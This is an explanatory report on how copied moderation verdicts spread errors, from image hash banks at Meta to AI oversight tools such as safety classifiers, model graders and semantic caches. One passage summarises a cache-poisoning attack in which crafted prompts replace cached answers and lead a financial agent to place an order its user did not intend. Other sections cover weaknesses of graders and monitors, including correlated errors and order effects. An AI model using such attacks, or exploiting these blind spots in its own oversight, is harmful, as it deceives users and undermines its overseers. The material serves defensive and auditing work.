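A random sample of verdicts can easily miss the one picture that causes most of the damage, as the invented platform in the opening section showed. A sample of matches can instead miss hundreds of wrong verdicts that were each copied only a few times. Suppose a bank of 10,000 verdicts has produced a million matches. One wrong verdict, on a picture that went viral, accounts for 400,000 of them, while another 500 wrong verdicts have only two matches each.

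| Mistake | Posts affected | In a sample of 300 matches | In a sample of 300 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viral picture | 400,000 | About 120 copies | 3% chance of including it |
| 500 obscure verdicts | 1,000 | 26% chance of including any copy | About 15 verdicts |

The sample of matches measures the harm to users, and would show that roughly 40% of the software's actions were wrong, almost all because of one picture. The sample of verdicts measures the reviewers' work, and would show that about 5% of their verdicts were wrong. The 500 mistakes on obscure pictures affect few people so far, but if one of those pictures goes viral, its wrong verdict will spread with it.

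The operator can do better than either sample alone, because it knows which entries have the most matches. Suppose the 100 most-copied entries account for 700,000 of the million matches. Reviewers recheck all 100, which are certain to include the viral picture. They then check 300 random posts from the remaining 300,000 matches and find one mistake. That suggests about 1,000 more wrongful actions, with an upper limit of about 4,700, so the total is about 401,000 and probably no more than 404,700. With the same 400 judgements on a simple random sample of matches, they could only have placed the total between about 350,000 and 450,000.

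For each of the 100 entries, reviewers should also look at several of the matching posts, because rechecking the entry alone doesn't reveal posts that falsely matched it or that needed a different verdict because of their context.

### What published error rates count

Few of the error rates that platforms and police publish are specific to matching.

| Published figure | What it divides | Does it include content not found by matching? |
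|---|---|---|
| Meta's wrongful removals, under 0.1% | Wrongful removals by everything people posted | Yes |
| Meta's precision, above 90% on Facebook | Correct removals by all removals | Yes |
| Meta's 0.12% after appeals for 2024 | Probably reversed decisions by all decisions | The percentage alone doesn't show this |
| Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act | The platform chooses | Yes, if it uses other automated tools |
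| Police counts of irrelevant reports | Irrelevant reports by all reports | Yes |

In 2025, Meta began publishing its precision, the share of posts it acted on that truly violated its rules. It estimates this by having people label a sample of those posts. According to a statement quoted by Social Media Today, precision in the third quarter was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta removed less than 1% of everything people posted that quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which is consistent with its wrongful-removal rate of under 0.1%.

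Based on the precision figures, up to one in ten removals on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram may have been mistakes. The sample also includes users who never complained, which avoids the main weakness of relying on appeals.

Precision is a poor measure of copied verdicts, though, because it combines matching with other software and with decisions by human reviewers. Suppose a platform makes 100 million removals, 40 million of them by matching, and 90% are correct overall. The 10 million wrongful removals could occur with matching right 99% of the time and everything else 84%, or with matching right 84% of the time and everything else 94%.

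Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, including mistakes by both software and people (*False Positive Volume*). Meta reported that a bug more than doubled this number for a "very brief period" in late 2025, while the overall rate stayed below 0.1%. A long reporting period can hide such an incident, because if wrongful removals doubled for three days of a 92-day quarter, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) breaks its data down by quarter, so an operator who wants to catch a bad bank entry needs much more frequent figures than Meta publishes.

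The 0.12% for 2024 is probably too low. If it counts only decisions that Meta reversed on appeal, it omits every mistake that nobody successfully appealed. If Meta reversed only one wrongful decision in ten, the true rate would be 1.2%.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it doesn't prescribe a formula. Two platforms with identical performance could therefore report very different rates by choosing different formulas. For the Facebook removals in Europe described in the opening section, dividing the 2,081 restored items by the 3.4 million removals gives 0.06%, while dividing them by the roughly 3,000 appeals gives about 69%. Neither figure measures the share of removals that were wrong.

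Police forces sometimes count how many reports from platforms proved irrelevant to a criminal investigation. These counts cover much more than matched pictures. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's apps sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, which passes such reports to police. More than 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual pictures, and over 2 million concerned abuse photos and videos. Matching software may have found some of the pictures, and classifiers or users may have found others.

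An irrelevant report can also come from a correct match. The picture may be legal in the country that receives the report, or someone may have shared it out of outrage. To identify matching errors, police would have to record how the platform found each item and why they closed the case.

### Meta's tools for finding bad entries

After the Colombian ruling, Meta described how it finds mistakes in its banks. It accepted the Board's first two recommendations only in part, because different teams run the banks and no single team could impose a uniform rule on all of them. Its reply, last updated in June 2023, described several tools:

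- *Spike alerts*, which covered most banks, detect sudden rises in appeals. Staff then review the entries, remove any mistakes and move the acceptable items to an ignore list.
- Meta's *appeals circuit breaker* requires a reasonable success rate as well as a small number of successful appeals. Some teams had this feature and Meta expected more to adopt it. The others were building ways to flag such content for review.
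- A *"hygiene sweep"*, which Meta was starting to test, looks for patterns in appeals that could reveal why false positives occur.
- For some established banks, staff identify content with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours, so that reviewers can reconsider it.

The 48 hours apply only to detecting a problem. In the Colombian case, detection worked, but the alert led to no correction for a month. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers who received the alert had told the team that could act on it. An operator should therefore measure the time from the first alert to the last restored post, and make one named person responsible for each alert.

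These tools also depend heavily on appeals, so they will miss mistakes that few people challenge. A quarterly update from Meta (2023) mentioned some checks that don't rely on appeals, including periodic clean-ups of the banks and alerts for entries that go viral. In some policy areas, staff were going through successful appeals by hand to find wrongly banked items. Meta planned to automate that work during 2023 to remove entries sooner after a successful appeal.

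Meta refused the third recommendation, to publish how often it banks items by mistake. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people, because a later step may correct an error from an earlier one. But the Board had asked for figures for each policy, and each figure may combine several banks. Meta could also have published the rates before and after correction, which would show how well the later steps work.

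The Board also wanted to know how much content these mistakes had affected, which an error rate for bank entries doesn't reveal.

### A rule that trips after five successful appeals

Meta has not published the thresholds that trigger its circuit breaker. Suppose an operator suspends an entry after five successful appeals. Almost 98% of the cartoon appeals succeeded. At that rate, the first five appeals would all succeed about 89% of the time, and at least five of the first six would succeed about 99% of the time. Under this rule, if reviewers had decided those appeals promptly, about 209 other people might not have needed to appeal.

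How much damage occurs first depends mainly on how many people appeal:

| Share of affected users who appeal | Average number of removals before the fifth successful appeal |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 50 |
| 1% | About 510 |
| 0.1% | About 5,100 |

Removals also continue while the appeals wait for a decision, so the real numbers would be higher. The 500 wrong verdicts with two copies each could not trigger the rule even if everyone appealed. A circuit breaker limits the damage from wrong verdicts that are copied many times, but the operator still needs the audit of verdicts to find the others.

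The rule can also suspend correct entries. Suppose a banned video has 100,000 copies, 1,000 people appeal, and reviewers wrongly grant 1% of the appeals. Those ten successful appeals are more than enough to trigger the rule. The operator can prevent this by also requiring that at least half of the decided appeals succeed, a condition the cartoon's appeals would easily have met.

However, this second condition can hide a false match. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 appeals come from people who posted an innocent look-alike, and all 40 succeed. The success rate for the entry is still about 5%, so nothing happens. If software groups the appeals by the picture people posted, instead of by the entry it matched, it will find a picture with 40 successes in 40 appeals. The operator can then put the look-alike on the ignore list and keep the entry.

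### Pausing an entry without waiting for appeals

By the end of 2025 Meta had adopted a rule that doesn't depend on appeals. Meta reported that when its software detects a high volume of matches for a banked item, the software stops acting on them until somebody reviews the item. If reviewers miss their deadline, the pause becomes permanent. If they find the item breaks no rule, they remove it from the bank.

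This improves on the system that failed in Colombia. Meta already had an alert for viral entries on that bank, but it relied on people to respond. The software now stops removals without waiting for a response, so wrongful ones no longer continue when people ignore a warning.

However, a correct verdict may lapse under this rule just when a harmful video is spreading fastest. After a terrorist attack, reviewers are busy and many people upload the same footage, so reviewers could miss the deadline for an entry that should stay. Meta's summary of the rule mentions no exception for the most harmful material. An operator could keep blocking matches to such material during the review but suspend any penalties for the people who posted it. The operator could also require a senior reviewer to confirm that an entry should lapse.

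Nobody outside Meta and the Board can judge how well the rule works, because Meta shared the details confidentially. In its update, Meta marked the recommendation as complete but didn't mention the year of progress data the Board had asked for.

The Board has since asked Meta to detect spikes in a similar way for symbols associated with dangerous organisations. A symbol can appear in thousands of different pictures, so mistakes about it may be spread over many entries, each with too few matches to attract attention. Meta replied that it would keep using its existing system while it assessed the idea.

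### Undoing a wrong verdict

Removing an entry from the bank only prevents new mistakes. To repair the old ones, an operator has to do several things in order:

1. **Suspend the entry.** Software should stop acting on new matches before anyone decides whether the verdict was wrong, except for the most harmful material.
2. **Review the verdict again.** Somebody who didn't make the original decision should judge the item and some of the posts that matched it. If the verdict was right and a look-alike caused the problem, the entry should go back into use.
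3. **Find every copy.** This is easy if the software recorded which entry caused each action. Otherwise the operator has to run the matcher again over everything it removed. It should also search its other banks, in case a reviewer added the same item under another policy.
4. **Restore the posts.** Software can usually restore plain copies at once. A person should check any copy that may break a different rule, such as one whose caption threatens a particular police officer. Labels and limits on reach need to go too.
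5. **Cancel the penalties.** The operator should recalculate each account's history as if the wrongful removal had never happened.
6. **Tell the users.** The notice should go to everyone affected, including people who didn't appeal, and should state that the platform made a mistake.
7. **Add the item to an ignore list.** This stops another reviewer's mistake from putting the same item back into use. The exemption should cover only the policy that the reviewers considered, since a cartoon that doesn't support a criminal group might still infringe somebody's copyright.

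The third step is hard because an appeal can change the recorded reason for a removal, as it did for the Colombian comment. A search limited to removals under the original rule would have missed that comment. The operator should search each post's full history, including reasons that later decisions replaced.

The platform must also still have the posts. The Board once asked Meta not to permanently delete the accounts and content affected by a case before the Board had reached a decision. In 2023 Meta was still assessing whether it could keep them for longer without breaching its data privacy duties. A platform that deletes removed posts after 30 days can't restore them if an audit finds the mistake on day 40. It can at least keep a record of the action, cancel the strike and invite the user to post again.

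Penalties can be hard to reverse because they build on one another. Suppose an account gets a strike for the cartoon on 1 March and two deserved strikes later that month, and the third strike suspends it. Deleting the first strike leaves two, too few for a suspension, so the software must also lift the suspension. If it only corrects the count, the user stays locked out with two strikes on record. Reports to police need a separate correction, sent to everyone who received the original report.

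### Classifiers trained on the copies

Many platforms also train classifiers on removed posts to find new content that breaks the rules. Deleting a wrong verdict from the bank may therefore not remove its effect on the classifier.

Suppose an operator trains a classifier on the million matches from the earlier example, where 40 per cent of the examples of banned content are copies of one innocent picture. If that picture is a cartoon of police violence, the classifier may learn to flag other cartoons about the police, including new ones that match nothing in the bank. Restoring the 400,000 posts doesn't stop the classifier from flagging other people's cartoons.

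The operator has to remove the wrongly labelled copies from the training data and retrain the classifier. Until then, the operator should send doubtful cases to reviewers instead of letting the classifier remove them. The test data need the same correction. If they contain copies with the same wrong label, a classifier that repeats the mistake by flagging the cartoon will score well, and a corrected one will seem less accurate.

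Keeping only one copy of each picture in the training data limits the problem in advance. The cartoon would then be one example among about 10,000, rather than 400,000 examples among a million. The operator should also store the bank entry that each label came from, because otherwise it can't find the affected examples after a correction.

### Correcting a list that many companies use

When companies share a bank, as members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism do, one wrong entry can cause removals at all of them. A member cannot tell from a hash what the item shows, so it may not be able to judge an entry until one of its own users posts matching content.

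The organisation that runs a list can delete an entry quickly, as NCMEC did after the audit of its list. But a company that scans uploads against a downloaded copy will keep matching the deleted entry until it updates that copy.

Suppose a wrong entry in a shared list causes 40 removals a day at each of 20 companies, and the list's owner then deletes the entry. Fifteen companies update their copies of the list every day, four update every week, and one imported the list once and never updates it.

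| Companies | Average delay | Wrongful removals after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 that update daily | Half a day | 300 |
| 4 that update weekly | 3.5 days | 560 |
| 1 that never updates | No end date | 14,600 in the first year |

One careless company causes about 94% of the wrongful removals in the year after the correction, so asking the others to update every hour would barely reduce the total. The list's owner could instead make each company's access expire unless it confirms that it has applied the latest corrections.

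A deletion also has to include a reason. If an entry just disappears, members can't tell whether the verdict was wrong, the owner found a duplicate or a group's legal status changed. Old posts need restoring only if the verdict was wrong. A useful correction would include the hash, the date, the reason and a request that each member report how many posts and accounts it had restored.

A member company that removes a post matching a shared hash might add a new hash of that post to its own bank, perhaps made with a different algorithm. Deleting the shared hash would leave the new one in place. If each company records which shared hash led to each of its own, it can delete both together.

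Some disagreements about a shared list come from differences in policy rather than mistakes. One company may ban all footage from a terrorist group while another allows news reports that include it. The second company should be able to stop using an entry for such footage without deleting it for everyone, but its objection should still reach the list's owner. If several members object to the same entry, the owner has a good reason to review it, even if no user has appealed.

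## Recognising where AI oversight copies human labels

A company that runs an AI model cannot have people read every conversation, so it has them judge a small sample and uses software to extend their judgements to the rest. The labels differ from a platform's ("this answer is dishonest" instead of "this picture is altered"), but errors can spread in the same ways and, in some systems, are much harder to trace.

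### Five places to look

| Where | Source verdict | What makes two items similar | What a false match does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier, a small model that decides whether to block a request | "Harmful" or "harmless" on a few thousand requests | Features the classifier learned | Blocks a harmless request or lets a harmful one through |
| Language model as grader | People's scores for a few example answers | The grader's reading of the examples | Gives a bad answer a good score, and may reward it in training |
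| Clustered transcripts | A reviewer's verdict on one conversation in the group | Distance between embeddings | Clears a conversation that nobody read |
| Stored safety decision | "Allow" or "refuse" for an earlier prompt | Embedding similarity above a threshold | Applies the old decision to a different kind of request |
| Training-data filter | Samples that people flagged | Learned features or embedding distance | Deletes useful text, or leaves harmful text in the training data |

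Developers openly use language models as graders and filters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes using one language model to check another as a default oversight tool, whose uses include grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying rewards and monitoring deployed systems.

Two other examples come from Google and concern content moderation or labelling in general, not the oversight of AI. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a language model retrieved examples so that it can enforce a rule against a new kind of violation within days. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google method in which a model labels a large pool of data and experts label only the confusing cases.

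The evidence that developers copy labels across clusters or reuse stored safety decisions is indirect. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer software that reuses stored answers for similar questions, according to *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A developer could store "allow" and "refuse" in the same way, or clear a whole cluster after reading one transcript, but this is an inference from how the tools work. If a model made the stored decision, that decision is already a copy of somebody's label before the software reuses it.

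### Stored answers that fit the wrong question

Software that reuses answers this way is called a *semantic cache*. It stores past questions with their answers, and when a new question is similar enough to an old one, it returns the old answer without running the model. It works much like an image bank and makes similar mistakes. For example, "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" have very similar embeddings but need different answers.

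Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, ran 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries through a cache that started empty. They counted a reused answer as correct if the benchmark's labels put the old and new questions in the same group. The last column below divides the wrong answers by the reused ones:

| Data and similarity threshold | Requests given a stored answer | Requests given a wrong stored answer | Share of stored answers that were wrong |
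|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chat, 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat, 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search, 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search, 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search, 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of wrong chat answers, but only because the cache answered half as many requests. The share of its answers that were wrong did not fall. The true error rates are probably lower than those measured, because the benchmarks' labels for very similar questions often proved unreliable in a blinded human check.

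*TweakLLM* (2025) reports that about 10% of reused answers were wrong on pairs of Quora questions, at a similarity threshold of only 0.70. The same threshold may not be safe with another embedding model, because scores from different models aren't comparable.

These rates probably overstate how often a cache would get a safety decision wrong. Questions about pausing and cancelling a subscription need different answers but the same verdict, "harmless", so a cache that confused them would still correctly allow both. The dangerous errors occur when similar questions need different verdicts. "How do I stop my neighbour's dog barking?" and "How do I stop my neighbour's dog breathing?" differ by one word, and a cache might apply the first verdict to the second question. A developer who stores safety decisions should therefore test mainly on pairs like these, which a random sample of traffic would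 rarely contain.

In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, raising the similarity threshold generally worked better than having a second model read the new question with the stored answer before the cache returned it. The second model was small and ready-made, and it checked the matches that were similar but not nearly identical. On the search queries, 21% to 50% of the answers it approved were wrong, depending on the settings, and 33% to 74% of those it rejected were right.

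They then trained the same model on labelled matches from each dataset, and it beat a fixed threshold in all 18 settings tested across the three datasets. So the check can work, but the model needs labels from the traffic it will see, and it copies those labels too.

Some designs run the check in the background so that users don't have to wait for it. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that a wrong approval then doesn't harm the request that prompted it but can affect every later request that gets the approved answer. It puts the added error rate at no more than the share of approvals that are wrong multiplied by the share of requests that approved entries serve. If 5% of approvals are wrong and approved entries serve 20% of requests, the limit is 1% of requests. This limit holds only if wrongly approved entries are used no more often than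 correctly approved ones. If a wrong approval covers a very common question, the error rate could be far higher, as with a viral picture in an image bank.

People can also cause cache matches on purpose. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made unrelated prompts match a victim's question without knowing the details of the embedding model. They report a hit rate of 86% when they tried to replace the victim's answer, and 90.6% when they targeted the tool calls of an AI agent. In one demonstration, a financial agent placed an order its user had not intended.

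Their paper also gives a limit that applies even without an attacker. If stored answers would be correct for only 60% of requests and the cache uses them for 80%, at least a quarter of the answers it returns must be wrong, however good the embeddings are. A developer who sets a target for how often the cache should answer may unknowingly set a minimum error rate.

The defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity* looks for text in a stored question that makes the question *less* similar to the new one and seems to have shaped the stored answer. It blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of crafted entries, depending on the kind of attack, while wrongly rejecting 5% of legitimate matches. But the researchers assumed that the model answers honest questions correctly. If a stored answer is an honest mistake, the stored question contains no suspicious text for the defence to find.

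### Why a learned grader is harder to audit

When an image matcher removes a picture, the operator can look up the entry it matched. Clusters and caches keep a similar record, and a system that retrieves judged examples can too. A trained classifier usually has no such record. During training, each human label slightly changes many of its internal numbers, and afterwards nothing links a blocked request to the labels that caused the block.

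As a result, several of the safeguards for image banks stop working. An auditor can't recheck the hundred most-copied source verdicts, because nobody can count the copies of each. An ignore list can exempt particular requests, but not other wordings of them. A circuit breaker has no single entry to suspend, so operators can only switch off the whole classifier or leave it running.

Collecting more labels often helps with careless mistakes, provided people make them independently. Suppose eleven people label eleven nearly identical requests, and each person has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If one person instead labels a single request and software copies that label to the other ten, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, and copying the label to another ten thousand requests wouldn't change that.

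Xin and Abouelseoud measured how many careless mistakes their checker could tolerate. They took 4,000 labelled matches, flipped some of the labels at random and trained on the result. The table shows how much training changed the chance that the checker scored a correct match above an incorrect one:

| Labels flipped | Chat | Search | Quora questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10.7 points | +1.7 | +8.3 |
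| 10% | +8.3 | +1.6 | +7.4 |
| 20% | +5.1 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| 30% | +2.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −10.1 | −1.1 | −3.7 |

Training still helped a little when almost a third of the labels were wrong. But training on only 50 or 200 correct labels made the checker slightly worse on search queries.

This tolerance doesn't extend to mistakes with a pattern. Suppose only 3% of a safety classifier's 10,000 labels are wrong, but all 300 are on questions from nurses about maximum doses, because the labelling guide treats any mention of an overdose as harmful. The classifier will probably learn to block these questions. Another 100,000 labels made under the same guide would reinforce the mistake, and a test set labelled under that guide would hide it.

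The mistake is even harder to notice when a model's own labels become training data. In the Google method that joejoe1313 describes, software groups the model's labels and looks for places where "positive" and "negative" overlap. Experts label those cases, the model trains on them, and the process repeats. According to the summary, this can cut the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000, which saves a great deal of expert time. The method works well for doubtful cases, but it can miss cases that the model labels wrongly with high confidence.

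Suppose a model labels 100 groups of 1,000 similar requests and gets every label in three of the groups wrong. Each request in those groups has the same label as its neighbours, so differently labelled requests don't overlap and no expert sees them. The next model learns from all 100,000 labels and agrees with nearly all of them, including the 3,000 wrong ones. If people labelled 300 requests drawn at random, about nine of their labels would contradict the model's and reveal the problem. A developer using this kind of method should keep some of the experts' time for a random sample, even though most of that time will seem wasted on easy cases.

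### Adding more graders

A developer who distrusts one model grader can ask several and take the majority. How much that helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If *n* graders have errors with an average correlation of *r* (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), a standard formula makes the panel worth about

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

independent graders.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model graders, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, making them equivalent to about 2.2. Adding graders soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent graders can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the average correlation. At a correlation of 0.39, a thousand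 graders would still be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

AI graders can all be wrong about the same item, which an average does not show. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine graders were right about 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong about 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong about fewer than one item. A rule that sends disagreements to a person would have missed all 51. About half of the confusions on those items came from overusing the label "contradiction".

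Better models don't seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis treated the graders as independent.

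Choosing graders that differ more helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers instead of its written answer. For one type of probe, pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Replacing written verdicts with probes reduced the share of false claims on which two overseers wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

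*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The study couldn't determine why. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. If some labels are wrong or debatable, graders that all disagree with them may not be making a mistake. It makes sense to have a second person review the items on which every grader contradicts the source verdict, because they could reveal either a fault the graders share or a bad label.

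### How well models reproduce an expert's preference

Some labels in AI oversight record judgements that experts disagree about, such as which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could predict this judgement. A model that did so reliably might take over some of the experts' work of reviewing ideas.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four of them read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after the discussion, had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Each "right answer" is therefore one person's preference. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The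 best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Even a score of 60% may overstate the models' ability. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% roughly half the time. Some evidence suggests Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts. Fable 5 already reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different research questions.

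A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might well raise both figures, but each label would then take more work, which copying is meant to avoid.

Baig and colleagues also tried teaching graders the usual way, by showing them examples that people had judged. This helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others. Models that had seen examples often relied on shortcuts in their written explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. They had learned a superficial feature of the source verdicts instead of the reasons for them, much as a perceptual hash can match a fake to its original because the backgrounds are the same.

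The models had two other faults. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, models tended to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Their explanations suggest that this drove 42% of their predictions on such pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. A developer can check for order effects without human labels by running each comparison in both orders, and can then send a person the pairs whose verdict changes.

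Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, little better than chance. About 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Only the labels that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussion were clearly better than chance, at 68%. A developer should therefore record how confident each labeller was, and should not copy a label until another expert has independently reached the same verdict.

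## Setting a statistical limit on copied errors

An audit finds mistakes that software has already copied. An operator can also limit errors in advance by choosing the loosest threshold that keeps wrong copies below, say, 1%. Software then copies labels only to content that meets the threshold, and people review the rest. Several such methods have mathematical proofs that they work, but the proofs depend on conditions that copying often doesn't meet.

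### One per cent of what?

Suppose software copies labels to 2,000 of 10,000 conversations. A limit of 1% of *all conversations* allows 100 wrong copies, which is 5% of the copied labels. A limit of 1% of *copied labels* allows only 20. The gap grows as the software copies fewer labels. If it copied 200, the first limit would allow half of them to be wrong.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats both as reasonable goals, since some users care about total harm and others about the average harm per decision. An auditor should ask which one a company means. The auditor should also ask what share of items the company copies labels to, because software that copies nothing meets every limit. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a single guarantee that covers the error rate among accepted items, the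 share accepted and the net benefit of accepting them.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for the first kind of limit. People judge *n* items, which form the calibration set. For each possible threshold, an item has a loss of 1 if software would give it a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. The operator then picks the loosest threshold at which

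**n ÷ (n + 1) × R + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α**

where *R* is the average loss in the calibration set, *B* is the largest possible loss and *α* is the limit. Here *B* is 1, so with *w* wrong copies in the calibration set the condition becomes

**(w + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α**

With 999 calibration items and a 1% limit, the threshold may produce at most nine wrong copies. Here are some invented results:

| Similarity threshold | Items copied | Wrong copies | (w + 1) ÷ 1,000 | Wrong share of copies |
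|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 320 | 16 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.97 | 200 | 9 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 3 | 0.4% | 7.5% |

The operator should choose 0.97. With fewer than 99 calibration items, even a threshold with no wrong copies would fail, because 1 ÷ 99 is more than 1%. The software could not copy anything.

The proof assumes that the calibration items and the next item are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging stream meet this condition. Suppose someone knew the right labels for all 1,000 items, including the new one, and chose the loosest threshold that gave at most ten wrong copies. Any of the 1,000 items is equally likely to be the new one, so its chance of getting a wrong label would be at most 1%. The operator knows only 999 labels and allows only nine mistakes, so their threshold is always the same or stricter, and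 the 1% limit still holds.

The last step of the proof works only if a stricter threshold can't increase the loss. Wrong copies as a share of all items meet this condition, because tightening the threshold can remove a wrong copy but can't create one. But wrong copies as a share of copied items can increase, as they do in the table, from 4.5% to 7.5%, when the threshold goes from 0.97 to 0.99. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise, the true error can be almost as high as the largest possible loss, whatever limit the operator sets.

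The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, but an operator has only one set. If no two similarity scores are tied, about 46% of calibration sets with 999 items would lead to a true error rate above 1%, and one in twenty would lead to a rate above about 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a 10% limit on tumour images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average error was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit. An operator who wants 90% confidence in one particular threshold should allow five wrong copies among the 999 instead of nine.

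### Limiting mistakes among the copied labels

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter. The guarantee then depends on how much the error changes when one item joins or leaves the calibration set. If one item can move the threshold a lot, the operator has to aim for a lower error rate to be safe.

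In a test with 1,000 calibration photographs, a classifier had to be right at least 90% of the time when it gave an answer. The estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. But the correction is an average over all items. If software answered for only a fifth of the items, 0.6 points would become 3 points among its answers, which is three times a 1% error limit. Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the calibration set, and has not yet proved that this estimate is always reliable.

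*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which chooses which labels to accept from a batch produced by an AI model. Suppose people check 999 of the model's labels and find 99 wrong. A batch of 10,000 new labels should then contain about 1,000 mistakes. If about 3% of the known mistakes reach a certain confidence threshold, about 30 of the 1,000 should reach it too. If 600 new labels reach the threshold, about 5% of them should be wrong. The method accepts as many labels as it can while keeping this estimate within the limit, and people or stronger models label the rest.

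When Huang and colleagues set a 5% limit on hard mathematics problems, 4.72% of the labels this method accepted were wrong, compared with 11.32% for the alternative they tested. On another set of problems, it accepted 95% of the correct labels, while the strongest alternative accepted 43%. As with conformal risk control, the error rate in a single batch can exceed the limit.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a way to limit the errors in a finished dataset that mixes expert and AI labels. This suits a developer building a test set, but the overall error rate can be low even when the rate among the AI labels is high. A guarantee for accepted items doesn't cover the rest, which *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) leaves to human review or a more specialised model.

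### Caches with an error limit

Operators of semantic caches, which reuse stored answers for similar questions, can also set a limit on errors. The vCache system keeps a separate record for each stored answer. Whenever it runs the model on a new question, it compares the model's reply with the closest stored answer. It uses these comparisons to estimate cautiously how likely the stored answer is to be wrong at each level of similarity. If the estimate is 4% and the limit is 1%, it reuses the answer a quarter of the time, because a quarter of 4% is 1%.

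The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that vCache was very cautious, making only 12% to 55% of the mistakes it was allowed on three sets of questions in random order. vCache can't reuse a stored answer until it has four comparisons for that answer, and 33% to 64% of questions were closest to an answer with fewer. Xin and Abouelseoud had the same problem with their version of vCache, which reused answers for a few per cent of requests at most.

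Cui and colleagues built a cache called Surplus, which shares evidence among differently worded versions of a question and uses its error allowance on the safest matches first. With a 1% limit, the two caches reused answers for these shares of questions:

| Questions | vCache | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% |

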